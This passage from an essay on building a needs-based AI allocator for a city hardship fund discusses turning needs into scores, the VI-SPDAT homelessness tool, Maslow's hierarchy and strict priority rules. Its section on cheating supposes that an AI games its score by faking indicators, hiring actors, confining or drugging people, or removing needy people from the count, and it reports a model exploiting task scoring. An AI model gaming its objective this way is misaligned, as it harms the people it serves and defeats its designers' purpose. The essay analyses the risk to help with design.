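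- Which alternatives to rule out. Rosa doesn't need a heater if the allocator may assume that she could leave her home. Someone has to say which sacrifices the system may expect of people before it agrees that they need help.
- How general the items should be, and who picks the satisfiers. Braybrooke, and Doyal and Gough, would include the people in need in these decisions, which seems wise, since Tom knows more than the designer does about what sort of company he can stand.
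- How the list changes. If it includes societal needs, someone has to revise it as the society changes, and should probably not leave this to the institution that pays for the items on it.
- Whether to count needs that only a few people have. Theorists disagree about this. Reader sees nothing morally special about needs rooted in common human nature, although she finds it understandable that public policy concentrates on widely recognized ones. A diabetic's need for insulin is easy to bring under a general heading like health care, but not every unusual need will fit under a heading so neatly.
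- Whether meeting the need is the allocator's job. One view is that only extreme need, where life or serious bodily harm is at stake, puts strangers under an obligation, and that love and moral support are up to people who already have some connection with the person. The philosopher Kimberley Brownlee disagrees, and argues for a general duty to associate with people whose core social needs nobody else has a special responsibility to meet. If she is right, Tom has a claim on his city even though no one in particular has neglected him. If she is wrong, he may need company quite badly and still have no claim on the hardship fund.

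## Measuring needs, and raising the score without meeting them

Suppose the city agrees that Tom has a claim to company, just as Rosa has a claim to warmth. The allocator can't measure either need directly, so its designer has to turn "Tom needs close relationships" into a number that can be compared with others. This takes five steps: state the general need, identify its satisfiers, choose an indicator (a measurable proxy for whether the person has what they need), set a threshold, and convert the result into a score. Every step after the first loses some information.

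### From a need to a number

Here is how the steps might go for one physical need and one social need.

| Step | Nutrition | Close relationships |
|---|---|---|
| General need | Enough of the right food to stay healthy | People who care about Tom and whom he cares about |
| Satisfiers | Groceries, delivered meals, help with cooking | Family, old friends, a lunch club he can stand |
| Indicator | Body mass index: weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres | Visits per week |
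| Threshold | 18.5 | One visit |
| Score | 1 at or above the threshold, otherwise 0 | 1 at or above the threshold, otherwise 0 |

These indicators are only examples, although 18.5 is the usual cut-off for underweight in adults.

The early steps work fairly well for nutrition, because doctors know which foods prevent which diseases. Most of the problems start with the indicator. The old man who lives on toast could have a normal body mass index and still be short of iron and vitamins. The threshold discards more information. For a woman 1.60 metres tall it falls at about 47.4 kilograms, so she scores 0 at 47 and 1 at 48, although one kilogram makes little difference to her health. At 35 kilograms she would be in serious danger but still score 0. Blood tests and a food diary would give a better picture, but they cost more and people have to agree to them.

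The losses begin earlier with close relationships, because nobody can say in advance which satisfiers will work. A volunteer's visits may grow into a friendship or remain a chore for both people. Counting visits gives a bored cousin's visit the same weight as an old friend's. Asking Tom how lonely he feels would get closer to what matters, but people adapt to solitude as they do to other kinds of deprivation. There is also no social equivalent of the 18.5 cutoff, since one visit a week is plenty for some people and leaves others miserable.

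*Positive AI* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2024) describes similar gaps for any AI system that aims at well-being. Designers lack methods for connecting small, detailed studies of people's experience with the large-scale metrics that a system can use. Well-being also changes more slowly than AI systems adjust. An allocator that updates every week will learn how to raise the number of visits long before it could learn whether Tom has made a friend.

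Adding the scores together also loses information about which need is unmet. If Tom gets 1 for nutrition and 0 for relationships, and a hungry man with a devoted family gets 0 and 1, they have the same total, even though only the hungry man needs a meal. A designer could keep the two scores separate, but an allocator that has to rank people must combine them somehow.

### A needs score in use

Many North American cities have ranked homeless people for housing with a score of this kind, the Vulnerability Index–Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT). It is a questionnaire rather than an AI system, but it does part of an allocator's job. OrgCode and Community Solutions made it by combining a street survey of medical vulnerability with a longer assessment (*VI-SPDAT Manual*, 2014). The US housing department has required communities it funds to assess people in a standard way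 and put the most vulnerable first, and more than a quarter of the roughly 400 local planning areas reported using the VI-SPDAT.

Because an interviewer reads out the questions and records the person's own answers, OrgCode (2021) tells agencies that staff need no special training. The questions cover housing history, risks, social life and daily functioning, and health. According to Homeless Hub's *New Research on the Reliability and Validity of the VI-SPDAT* (2018), high scorers are directed toward permanent housing with support, middling scorers toward short-term help with rent, and low scorers toward ordinary affordable housing, so a single point can decide which of these a person gets.

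In OrgCode and Community Solutions' *Vulnerability Index* (2015), a Canadian version, people get one point for being 60 or older and one for usually sleeping anywhere but a shelter, so sleeping on a friend's sofa earns the same point as sleeping in a doorway. OrgCode's *Vulnerability Index* (2023) awards a point for six months of homelessness in the past year, or for two or more episodes in the past three years that total at least 18 months. Ten years on the street therefore earns the same point as six months, and adding the points also sets the relative weight of quite different things, so that being 60 counts exactly as much as sleeping outdoors.

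The evidence suggests that the questionnaire is unreliable. *Reliability and Validity of the Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT)* examined records of 1,495 people who answered it between 2014 and 2016, using smaller subsamples for particular tests. Homeless Hub reports that 89% of the people who took it twice got a different total the second time. That figure may overstate the problem, because it includes one-point changes and people's circumstances do change. A more troubling finding is that having a health condition was sometimes associated with *lower* measured vulnerability. The questions on social life and daily functioning were particularly poor measures of vulnerability, and total scores did not significantly predict who would return to homeless services.

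That study covered the first version, which included some interviewer ratings that later versions dropped. In Utah, researchers studied assessments from 2014 to 2022, including those of 7,169 people who took the VI-SPDAT. *Research Identifies Limitations to Reliability of Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tools (SPDATs)* (2025), a summary by the National Low Income Housing Coalition, reports poor internal reliability, meaning that the questions didn't consistently measure one thing. Scores agreed better when the same provider did both interviews. The longer assessment, which requires trained staff, was more reliable, so part of the problem seems to come from keeping the interview quick.

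### Who the score missed

The most useful evidence on racial differences is in *Coordinated Entry System Triage Tool Research and Refinement* (2023), a project by the University of Southern California and community partners in Los Angeles. The researchers compared the scores from 71,747 assessments of 54,543 people with what happened to those people over the next two years. They searched county records for "adverse events": emergency or inpatient visits, mental health crises, jail bookings or probation, diagnoses of substance use disorder, and deaths.

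They measured accuracy by the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen person who had an adverse event scored higher than a randomly chosen person who didn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, a perfect tool gives 1, and the VI-SPDAT got 0.54.

To compare racial groups they used the generalized false negative rate:

$$\text{GFNR} = \mathbb{E}[\,1 - p \mid Y = 1\,]$$

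Here *p* is the predicted probability of an adverse event, and *Y* = 1 means that the event happened. The rate is therefore the average of 1 − *p* among people who had an adverse event. For White participants it was 54%, so those who had an adverse event had an average predicted risk of 46%. For Black participants the rate was 5.9 points higher, so the corresponding average risk was about 40%. The gap for Latinx participants was 3.2 points, and the largest for any group was 8.5.

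The team then used machine learning to choose and reweight the questions.

| | VI-SPDAT | Revised tool |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 35 | 19 |
| AUC | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Adverse events among the highest-scoring tenth | 49% | 57% |
| Gap in missed risk, Black compared with White | 5.9 points | 0.7 points |
| Gap in missed risk, Latinx compared with White | 3.2 points | 0.2 points |

A version the team optimized for accuracy alone reached 0.64, so they gave up some accuracy to narrow the gaps. A model that used about 100 pieces of information, including people's health and justice records, reached 0.83. Adverse events can evidently be predicted much more accurately than a short questionnaire allows, but predicting them that well means looking through people's records.

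The revised tool is better by the standard the team chose with help from community advisers, but there is some reason to doubt that standard. It uses future appearances in certain county records as a stand-in for vulnerability. Someone who sleeps outdoors, avoids hospitals and never meets the police could suffer badly for two years without appearing in those records. Bookings also depend on what the police do, so if they treat racial groups differently, the fairness test will partly reflect that difference.

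The score has moved far from an ordinary idea of need. More than 24 hours in police detention in the past six months earns five points, while being 60 or older still earns one. That makes sense if detention predicts later entries in the records, but it would be an odd way to decide who most needs a home. None of the 19 questions is about whether the person has anyone to rely on. The statistical procedure originally kept only nine questions, and the advisers put back others they thought important. USC also warns against using the score as a cut-off or to decide which kind of housing suits someone.

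### What has replaced it

Los Angeles has adopted the 19-question approach. Los Angeles County (2025) calls the new version the Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool. The county planned to train staff during 2025 and then check whether the tool scores people of color more fairly. Training was still going on in April 2026, according to *Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool (LA HAT) Training* (2026).

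Seattle and the surrounding King County stopped ranking people by the VI-SPDAT in October 2020. *Coordinated Entry Assessments* (2025), from the King County Regional Homelessness Authority (KCRHA), cites invasive questions and racial inequity. The county first switched to using medical records to find people at high risk from COVID-19. In April 2023 it adopted a ranking that starts with how long people say their current homelessness has lasted. This measure relies on self-report and is a poor guide to other known risk factors. By September 2025, KCRHA's *Coordinated Entry Updates* (2025) listed tools from Austin, Southern Nevada and Portland among the alternatives under review.

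Racine CoC (2023), a planning body in Wisconsin, chose another total score based on self-reported answers, out of 103 points. The old questionnaire, the VI-SPDAT, is still in use in some places, and Bitfocus' *Spanish Forms & Manuals* lists forms for it with updates from June 2025. No single tool has replaced it, and most of these replacements still turn a conversation into a number.

### Three ways to cheat

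The VI-SPDAT went wrong without anyone trying to exploit it. A system that is good at finding whatever actions raise its objective would put much more pressure on a needs score. Such exploitation is already a practical problem with strong models. METR, which evaluates them, reported in a June 2026 post that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited the scoring of its tasks.

The simplest way to raise the score without meeting the need is to change the indicator directly. The woman who weighs 47 kilograms can cross the nutrition threshold by drinking half a litre of water before the weigh-in. The allocator could pay someone to knock on Tom's door every Monday, stay for a minute and log a visit. If it had to reduce adverse events in county records, it could steer people toward hospitals outside the county system.

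The AI system could also change people so that they need less. Persuasion can't reduce how many calories someone needs, but confining them to bed can. A drug that made Tom indifferent to other people might reduce any need for company that depends on his psychology. Such changes are worse than a false entry in a database, because the person really would need less and the indicator could therefore be accurate afterwards.

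Some changes of this kind are clearly good. Treating an overactive thyroid also lowers the number of calories a person needs, and nobody would want an allocator to avoid it. A calorie score can't distinguish this treatment from confinement. Confinement is bad because the person loses movement, health and freedom, so the designer has to include those in the objective or forbid confinement outright. A list of needs that includes autonomy, like Doyal and Gough's, would capture part of the loss, but only if the measure of autonomy were harder to manipulate than the measure of nutrition, which seems doubtful.

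The remaining way to raise the score is to remove needy people from the count. Suppose ten people are enrolled with the fund and six have enough to eat, for a score of 60%. If the allocator removes two of the hungry people for missing appointments, the score becomes six out of eight, or 75%, though nobody is eating more. If one of the hungry people dies instead, the score rises to 67%. The designer can stop this by counting everyone who was enrolled at the start and treating the needs of those who die or disappear as unmet. But then the allocator has a reason to keep difficult cases from enrolling, perhaps with a long application form. Counting the number of people with enough to eat, instead of the share, gives it a reason to enrol people who were never hungry.

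### Simple objectives and perverse instantiation

Fixing each of these flaws makes the objective longer, and there is an old argument that it would have to be very long. In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, argued against giving an AI system a simple utility function such as the amount of happiness in the world. He argued that people value many things for their own sake, not only as sources of happiness. He would refuse, for example, to rewire his own brain to enjoy an illusion of scientific discovery. If the function leaves out something people value, a powerful system that maximizes it will sacrifice that thing for even a small gain in whatever the function includes. Yudkowsky thought people had no more chance of compressing human morality into a simple function than of compressing a large computer file into ten bits, which can distinguish only 1,024 files.

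A list of needs covers more than a single quantity like happiness, but it deliberately leaves out a great deal. If the allocator controlled Rosa's possessions, it could sell her piano to pay for slightly better insulation, because the list includes warmth but not music. Setting a threshold above which extra warmth doesn't count would remove this reason to sell the piano, but only once the flat was warm enough.

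A utilitarian can answer Yudkowsky by separating what people want from what is good for them. Someone may pursue discovery all their life and still benefit from it only so far as it makes them happy. This defends happiness as a theory of welfare, but it doesn't make happiness safe to maximize if the theory is wrong. Defenders of needs can reply more modestly that a hardship fund doesn't have to pursue everything of value. That seems fair for an allocator that can only hand out grants, since it can't sell anyone's piano. The reply is much weaker for a system that runs a city's housing, health care and transport, because such a system could damage many things its designer never thought to list.

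In *Friendly superintelligent AI*, Prinzing uses Nick Bostrom's term "perverse instantiation" for carrying out an instruction literally in a way that defeats its purpose. A system told to maximize human happiness might use brain electrodes to keep people in a permanent, empty euphoria. Prinzing sets aside the difficulty of defining happiness or teaching the concept to a machine, because he thinks the choice of goal would still be a problem even if that difficulty were solved. By the same reasoning, a perfect definition of "need" wouldn't be enough. He also finds "promote well-being" too vague, since it could mean maximizing the total, raising the lowest level or getting everyone to some threshold.

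His solution is to instruct the system to love everyone equally. He means the love between friends and family and the compassion people feel for those in distress. He cites psychological studies in which people treat caring about someone's well-being for that person's own sake as essential to love. Love also comes with limits, since nobody who killed a healthy man to give his organs to five patients could plausibly claim to have loved him.

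Prinzing prefers this to Yudkowsky's own proposal, coherent extrapolated volition. Under that proposal, a system would work out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, and act where those wishes agree. Prinzing thinks the calculation would be impossibly large, and that a system would have no examples of idealized wishes to learn from, whereas it could study plenty of real loving relationships. He also expects the idealized wishes to agree on little beyond basics such as food, shelter and chances to socialize. He wasn't arguing for needs as the objective, but this last point gives them some support.

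Love would rule out drugging Tom into indifference, and it has the advantage that it isn't a quantity to maximize. But needs would still have to be measured, because even a loving welfare officer with one grant and two applicants has to find out who is worse off. Developers would also need some way to tell whether the system was acting lovingly, and if they trained it on people's ratings, the ratings would be another proxy. Prinzing suggests that people with incompatible ways of life could each have their own part of the planet, but that does little to help decide whether Rosa or Tom should get a grant they both want.

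### Whether needs are harder to fake

Defenders of needs can fairly point out that a starving woman kept in bliss by electrodes is still starving, because needs concern facts about people's bodies and their relations with others. So a needs-based objective would correctly count the electrodes as a failure, while an objective of reported happiness would count them as a success. But the allocator pursues its score, and its measure of an objective fact can be unreliable, as the half-litre of water shows. In practice, the allocator can be relied on to meet a need only if that is the easiest way to raise the score.

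For physiological needs, the designer can often make the score hard to fake by combining body weight with blood tests, tests of muscle strength and a doctor's examination, and by having people outside the system carry out surprise checks. Faking all of these together would probably be more trouble than providing meals. These safeguards work best for physiological needs, but they don't stop an allocator from reducing the need itself.

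Safety is harder to measure because it partly concerns things that haven't happened yet. Deaths and broken bones are difficult to hide, but the number of reported assaults falls if victims stop going to the police or people are too frightened to leave home. Locking everyone indoors would prevent some street violence, so it would raise the safety score even if street violence were measured accurately.

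With love and belonging, the measure can show a need as met when the theory counts it as unmet. Whether anyone cares about Tom is a social fact, and he can be wrong about it. If the allocator hired an actor to befriend him, his need for friendship would remain unmet however pleased he was, but visit counts and his own reports could look the same as with a real friend. The allocator could also hire an actor quickly, whereas nobody can supply a real friendship on demand.

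The allocator could fake other people's esteem for Rosa in much the same way. Her self-respect raises a different problem because it is at least partly her own attitude. If constant flattery makes Rosa respect herself more, the result isn't obviously fake. The designer could count only *deserved* self-respect, but then the allocator would have to judge what Rosa deserves.

Self-actualization is probably no harder to fake than happiness, because nobody can observe what Rosa might have become. The most likely indicator is her own sense of fulfilment, which the allocator could raise by helping her develop her abilities or by persuading her that she has already developed them fully.

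One response would be to score only the lower needs and pay for clubs, classes and visits without making their results a target. That would protect the higher needs from manipulation, but funding these activities wouldn't raise the allocator's score, so somebody would have to set aside a budget for them that the allocator couldn't redirect.

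## Maslow's order and the evidence for it

A designer who scores only the lower needs has to know which needs are lower, and would probably use Maslow's order. Maslow based it mainly on clinical experience, and said that whether to accept it would depend on research nobody had yet done. The popular version also goes well beyond what he claimed.

### Prepotency

Prepotency is Maslow's term for the tendency of an unmet lower need to dominate a person's motivation. Maslow (1943) argues in *A Theory of Human Motivation* that someone who lacks food, safety, love and esteem will most probably want food more than anything else. If the hunger is extreme, it also takes over their memory, attention and plans. A starving man dreams about food and thinks he would be perfectly happy if he were guaranteed enough of it for life. He is wrong, because once he eats regularly, hunger stops driving him and he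 begins to want safety, and later love, which he may have sneered at when he was starving.

The theory therefore claims that deprivation makes a need dominant and that gratification allows the next need to emerge. Either claim could be true without the other, so researchers have tested them separately.

Maslow thought that most normal people are partly satisfied and partly unsatisfied in all five needs at once, and that a higher need emerges gradually, before the lower one is fully satisfied. If a lower need is only 10% satisfied, the next one up may not be visible, but when the lower need is 25% satisfied, the next may have emerged by 5%. Most behaviour also serves several needs together. For example, people eat for comfort as well as for calories. To illustrate the usual pattern, Maslow gave percentages for an average citizen that he called arbitrary. The right-hand column below is simple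 subtraction.

| Need | Satisfied | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Physiological | 85% | 15% |
| Safety | 70% | 30% |
| Love | 50% | 50% |
| Self-esteem | 40% | 60% |
| Self-actualization | 10% | 90% |

A designer who used these figures to target the largest shortfall would begin with self-actualization, while one who followed prepotency would begin with the unmet 15% of physiological needs. The figures measure how satisfied people typically are, not where the next grant would do the most good.

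Maslow also warned against generalizing from emergencies. He thought chronic, extreme hunger was rare in most known societies, and that anyone who judged human goals by the behaviour of starving people would overlook most of those goals. His warning is hard to apply to a hardship fund, because the people it deals with are unusually deprived but seldom face famine; Rosa, for example, is cold but still thinks about her daughter.

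### The exceptions

Maslow said the order was "not nearly as rigid" as he might have implied, and he listed seven kinds of exception.

Some exceptions to Maslow's order are differences between people. In the most common reversal, a person seems to care more about esteem than about love, although Maslow suspected that such people are seeking love by trying to look strong. Some creative people keep creating even when their other needs are unmet.

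In other cases a need has disappeared. Someone who has lived through chronic unemployment may be content for the rest of their life as long as they have enough food. Maslow also believed that some people deprived of affection in infancy permanently lose the desire for it. This is the same problem of adaptation that Gabriel found in revealed preferences. An allocator that went by what currently drives people would offer only food to those whom unemployment had damaged most.

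People can also underrate a need that they have always been able to meet. Maslow describes a man who gives up his job rather than lose his self-respect, starves for six months or so, and is then willing to take the job back even if it means losing his self-respect. Maslow treats the later judgement as a correction of the earlier one. But he also says that extreme hunger makes people dismiss love and freedom as useless. The hungry man knows more about hunger than he did before, but he may also be less able to think about anything else, so it's hard to see why he should be the better judge.

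One exception arises because the order describes what people want, while behaviour also depends on other things. A person deprived of both food and respect may want food more and still act for the sake of respect. The last exception is martyrs, who give up everything for an ideal. Maslow thought that people whose needs were well met early in life could tolerate deprivation better later, which would partly explain how martyrs endure it.

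These qualifications make the theory more believable but harder to test. Someone who gives up food for a cause may be a martyr, may have underrated hunger, or may want food most and be acting against that want. Maslow adds that needs are more often unconscious than conscious, so it is doubtful that a questionnaire could detect their order.

### Where the pyramid came from

The familiar pyramid leaves out most of these qualifications, and Maslow didn't draw it. Bridgman, Cummings and Ballard (2019), in *Who Built Maslow's Pyramid?*, searched his published work and his archive at the University of Akron and found no pyramid. The earliest triangular version they found was a flight of steps in a 1957 management textbook by Keith Davis. The first proper pyramid was probably one that Charles McDermid, a consulting psychologist, published in his 1960 article "How Money Motivates Men". McDermid wanted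 to help managers get the most motivation at the lowest cost.

Bridgman and colleagues also trace several simplifications to Douglas McGregor, who brought Maslow's ideas into management. In a 1957 address, McGregor admitted that he was overgeneralizing and leaving out important qualifications, but the version sent to 30,000 members of the American Management Association omitted this admission. Bridgman and colleagues are a little hard on McGregor when they attribute to him, and not to Maslow, the idea that a satisfied need no longer motivates anyone. Maslow makes the same claim in his paper and says other theories have missed it. The claim fits with the rest of what Maslow wrote only because he thought needs are seldom completely satisfied.

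"Who Built Maslow's Pyramid?" (Bridgman, Cummings and Ballard, 2019) prefers a ladder to a pyramid, because a climber has hands and feet on several rungs at once and can move down as well as up. The ladder is a fair picture of Maslow's 1943 theory, provided readers don't take it to mean that one need must be fully satisfied before the next emerges.

According to *Rediscovering the Later Version of Maslow's Hierarchy of Needs*, Maslow also amended the top of the hierarchy in 1969, adding self-transcendence, roughly devotion to something beyond oneself, as a step after self-actualization. Buckler (2025), in *Maslow's greatest critic was... Maslow*, connects this with what Maslow called the plateau experience, a serene state that a person can enter voluntarily and that includes an acceptance of mortality. Buckler's article critiques how educational psychologists use the hierarchy and doesn't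 test the hierarchy itself.

Self-transcendence is an odd goal for an allocator meant to improve people's welfare, because a person who has it may care more about a cause than about their own welfare. A designer who uses Maslow's hierarchy therefore has to choose between the earlier version and the later one, which includes self-transcendence and is harder to use.

### Tests of the order

Mahmoud Wahba and Lawrence Bridwell published the best-known early review in 1976. They looked at ten studies that used factor analysis, a method that finds groups of questions people tend to answer similarly. If the five needs are distinct, questions about esteem should form one group and questions about belonging another. None of the studies recovered all five groups cleanly. Three further studies asked people to rank needs. Overall, the evidence for a hierarchy was partial at best.

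They also reviewed tests of Maslow's two claims about how the order works. The first is that deprivation makes a need dominant, so people should give most importance to their least satisfied needs. Studies comparing people at a single time gave no clear evidence of this except for self-actualization, the level that would be least useful to a hardship fund. The second is that satisfying one need brings out the next, so greater satisfaction at one level should be followed by greater concern with the level above. To test this, researchers have to follow the same people over time. Edward Lawler and J. Lloyd Suttle, for example, surveyed 187 managers in two organizations and surveyed them again up to a year later. The longitudinal studies in the review did not support this second claim.

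These results count against the theory, but not decisively. Managers with steady jobs have mostly met their physiological needs, so researchers can learn little from them about what happens when people go hungry. According to Bridgman and colleagues, Wahba and Bridwell called it "almost a nontestable theory" because Maslow had defined his ideas so loosely, while many management researchers blamed the failures on their own studies. If researchers can explain away every failed test, the theory might still be true, but a designer can hardly cite it as evidence for ranking one applicant above another.

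The evidence about the bottom of the order is better. In an experiment that began in 1944, Ancel Keys and colleagues at the University of Minnesota kept 36 healthy men on a semi-starvation diet for about six months. The men became preoccupied with food, and many withdrew from other people and lost interest in sex, much as Maslow would have predicted. But hunger did not control what they did. They were conscientious objectors who had volunteered in the hope of helping famine victims, and most of them completed the study.

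Louis Tay and Ed Diener ran a much broader test in *Needs and Subjective Well-Being Around the World* (2011), using Gallup World Poll answers from more than 60,000 people in 123 countries. The poll asked, for instance, whether people had been short of money for food and whether they had anyone to count on in an emergency. Tay and Diener grouped the answers into basic needs, safety, social needs, respect, mastery and autonomy. They compared these with three measures of well-being: how people rated their lives overall, their positive feelings and their negative ones.

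The results support Maslow's claim that the needs are universal. People whose needs were met reported greater well-being in every part of the world. In Medical Xpress' *Researchers look for ingredients of happiness around the world* (2011), Diener called the theory "largely correct" on these grounds. This supports putting the needs on a list, whatever their order.

The results on order are mixed. People tended to meet the social and psychological needs in a fairly similar order across countries, but whether they had enough food and safety depended heavily on where they lived. This is a reason to be careful about inferring motivation from the order in which needs are met. If nearly everyone in a rich country has enough to eat, this may only show that the country is good at supplying food.

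Diener also noted that people could report good relationships and self-actualization even when their basic and safety needs were "not completely fulfilled". This contradicts the textbook pyramid, but it is less of a problem for Maslow's own theory, because he thought almost nobody's needs were completely fulfilled.

The most useful finding for an allocator is Tay and Diener's that the association between each need and well-being was largely independent of whether the person's other needs were met. Among people equally short of food, those with friends tended to feel better than those without. These results suggest that sending Rosa a visitor before repairing her boiler wouldn't be a waste of money, because company can do people good even while they are cold.

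The evidence is correlational, however. Cheerful people may make friends more easily and also be more likely to tell an interviewer that they have what they need. The poll's questions about food also cover a wide range of hardship, most of it far milder than what the men in Minnesota went through, and friends might help much less when hunger is that severe.

Tay and Diener also found that basic needs were most strongly associated with people's overall rating of their lives, whereas social needs and respect were most strongly associated with positive feelings. The same data therefore support putting food first if welfare is how people judge their lives, and give some support to putting company first if welfare is how people feel from day to day. To rank the needs, a designer has to choose between these theories of welfare, a choice that listing the needs seemed to postpone.

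### Other accounts of the same needs

Psychologists who found Maslow's order too rigid have revised it in different ways. Clayton Alderfer kept an order but argued that people can move down it as well as up. His theory, which the textbook publisher Lumen Learning presents as a modification of Maslow's, reduces the five needs to three: existence, relatedness and growth. Alderfer held that people can pursue all three at once, and that someone frustrated at one level may want more of a lower one instead. For example, a worker with no prospect of interesting work may put more effort into friendships, and someone with no friends may care more about pay.

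If Alderfer is right, requests are a poor guide to which need is unmet. Tom might ask the fund for more money for food because he is lonely, and the allocator would record a physiological need. Giving him the money would do little harm, but it wouldn't help much either, and he would probably ask again. Maslow similarly thought that a desire for an ice cream might really be a desire for love.

Self-determination theory, developed by Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, replaces Maslow's ranking with three unranked psychological needs: autonomy, competence and relatedness. People require all three to do well. Deci and Ryan identify these needs by their effects on people's growth and well-being, so a person can need autonomy without particularly wanting it. This is closer than prepotency to the idea of a categorical need, because it concerns what happens to people who go without. But the theory doesn't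 cover food and shelter, and without a ranking, an allocator that relied on it would have no basis for choosing when more autonomy for Tom meant less company.

Kenrick, Griskevicius and colleagues (2010), in *Renovating the Pyramid of Needs*, keep the hierarchy and rebuild it on evolutionary theory. They retain physiological needs, self-protection and esteem, which they connect with status. They replace self-actualization at the top with finding a mate, keeping a mate and parenting. They also allow the levels to overlap, because needs don't disappear once people have met them. According to Pacific Standard's *Maslow's Pyramid Gets a Makeover*, a need reappears when something prompts it, so a well-fed, sociable man who hears a window break at night will think about safety.

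Kenrick and colleagues argue that Maslow often failed to separate three questions about motives: how a motive helped people's ancestors survive and reproduce (its evolutionary function), when in life it appears (its development), and which motive takes over when a situation triggers several (cognitive priority). The answers can differ. For example, babies want food long before they want status, but an adult may skip lunch to impress an employer.

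None of these questions is about what matters most. Reproduction obviously matters in evolution, but a public fund would have no good reason to rank finding a mate above self-respect, and people without children aren't missing the highest part of a good life. Kenrick's revision is probably better biology than Maslow's original, but that doesn't make it a better ranking for an allocator.

### From what drives people to what matters

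Suppose that Maslow's account of motivation were entirely correct. An allocator that used it would be relying on an argument like this:

1. When a person has two unmet needs, the lower one dominates what the person wants.
2. If one need dominates what a person wants, it is more important to meet that need than the other.
3. So it is more important to meet the lower need.

Psychological evidence bears on the first step, but the second is a claim about value, which Maslow didn't defend. At the end of his paper, he says he hasn't dealt with the problem of values or the relation between needs and what is "good" for a person. He also questions whether going without love matters any less than a vitamin deficiency, and suggests that a person thwarted in *any* basic need is sick. So he probably didn't mean his order as a ranking of importance.

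A designer could defend the second step by claiming that what people want most is best for them. But that is a desire theory of welfare, and it would bring back the preference-based approach that needs were supposed to replace. It also fits badly with Maslow's examples. The starving man is mistaken about what would make him happy for life, and the man whose unemployment has left him wanting only food may be badly off in ways he no longer notices.

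A more careful defence treats strong wants as evidence of danger. This is reasonable for thirst and severe hunger, since people who never felt thirsty wouldn't live long. But some dangers don't produce any want. Carbon monoxide has no smell, and high blood pressure usually has no symptoms. Strong wants can also be misleading, as when an addict in withdrawal wants heroin more than food. An allocator with access to medical knowledge has better evidence of danger than the strength of people's wants.

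Maslow hints at another defence in a footnote, where he says that a good society would allow people's highest purposes to emerge by satisfying their prepotent needs. On this view, food comes first because it makes everything else possible. But this explains only the order in which needs should be met, and it suggests that the highest purposes ultimately matter most. Food would lose its priority whenever someone could pursue those purposes while hungry, and Tay and Diener's results suggest that people often can.

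Someone can accept Maslow's psychology and still rank the needs in the opposite order by value. John Stuart Mill argued in 1861 that people who know both bodily and intellectual pleasures wouldn't give up the intellectual ones for any quantity of the bodily ones. Mill was ranking pleasures, not needs, and the people whose judgment he relied on were presumably not hungry. But someone who agreed with him could consistently hold that hunger motivates people most strongly and that thought and friendship are worth more.

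Hunger strikers give up food for a political aim. Maslow can reconcile this with the first step of the argument, since they may still want food more than anything and choose not to act on it. They are a more serious problem for the second step. If food is more important than the cause because hunger dominates what the striker wants, then every hunger striker is making a mistake. Some may be, but a prisoner who understands the risk and has thought about it for months isn't obviously confused, and the strength of the prisoner's hunger doesn't show that the cause matters less. Strikers can agree that food matters a great deal, and their protest works only because everybody knows this, but it doesn't follow that food matters more than the cause.

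When parents go without food so that their children can eat, the order of importance is not reversed, because the child's hunger is also a physiological need and the parent has only decided whose hunger to relieve. Love may still be a stronger motive for the parent than hunger. An allocator that inferred importance from behaviour would rate a mother's need for food as low if she kept giving her dinner away, even though she may need it more than anyone else the fund deals with.

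The most promising way to support an order of importance is to compare harms directly, without considering motivation. People without water die within days, and severe cold can kill a frail person overnight, whereas loneliness usually harms people over months or years. These harms differ in what Wiggins calls badness and urgency, which gives an allocator good reason to deal first with anything that threatens someone's life. But the evidence for this priority comes from medicine, and Maslow's order adds nothing to it.

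Comparing harms also ranks particular shortfalls rather than whole categories of need. A flat at 10 degrees in January is probably more harmful than a month without visitors, but five years without visitors may well be more harmful than a flat at 17 degrees. The comparison gives even less support to a fixed order higher up the hierarchy. The evidence on harm considered here does not show whether a lack of esteem is generally worse for people than a lack of belonging, so a designer who ranks one above the other has to defend that ranking on moral grounds.

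## Strict priority: basic needs always first

Suppose a designer ranks an AI system's objectives, with physiological needs first, safety second and belonging third. The simplest rule for applying this order is strict priority, under which any gain in a higher-ranked objective outweighs every gain in lower-ranked ones. The technical name is lexicographic priority, because dictionaries order words the same way. "Azure" comes before "baa" because *a* comes before *b*, regardless of the remaining letters.

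To use the rule, the allocator writes each option as a list of scores, with the most important need first. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, give the standard definition for comparing two such lists, *u* and *v*:

$$u >_{\text{lex}} v \iff \text{for some } k,\quad u_1 = v_1,\ \dots,\ u_{k-1} = v_{k-1}\ \text{ and }\ u_k > v_k$$

The allocator finds the first entry where the lists differ and chooses the list with the higher number there. Later entries count only when all the earlier ones are exactly equal.

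*Choice, Expectations and Measurability* (Georgescu-Roegen, 1954) is an early use of the idea in economics. It contrasts wants with utility and gives wants a structure of their own. Georgescu-Roegen used lexicographic ordering to attack the Archimedean axiom, roughly the assumption that enough of one good can always make up for a lack of another. According to Stahn (2006), in *Ordre lexicographique, besoins et préférences dans l'œuvre de Georgescu-Roegen*, he didn't carry the argument through.

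### Two plans for 10,000 people

In this example, the city's allocator looks after 10,000 people and has two plans for next year. The table shows the share of people who would have each need met under each plan.

| Need | Plan A | Plan B | Change from A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physiological | 0.9990 | 0.9991 | 1 person more |
| Safety | 0.80 | 0.60 | 2,000 people fewer |
| Belonging | 0.70 | 0.30 | 4,000 people fewer |

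Strict priority picks Plan B because it meets one more person's physiological needs than Plan A does. It would still pick Plan B if nobody were safe or had any company under that plan. But if Plan B helped one person fewer at the first level, the plans would tie there, and strict priority would pick Plan A for doing better on safety. The safety of 2,000 people therefore depends on whether one more person's physiological needs are met.

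How bad this seems depends on what happens to that person. If Plan B saves someone from starving, at least some people would accept the tradeoff. If it takes a woman from 47 to 48 kilograms, which puts her over the nutrition threshold, hardly anyone would. The rule treats these cases alike because each adds one person to the first line. Even Maslow's account of motivation is less strict than this rule.

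### Why a single number isn't enough

A weighted sum can imitate strict priority in this example. The designer could count the people whose needs are met at each priority level and give each person 10,001 times the weight of a person one priority level lower. With only 10,000 people, the losses at all lower priority levels combined could not outweigh one person at the level above.

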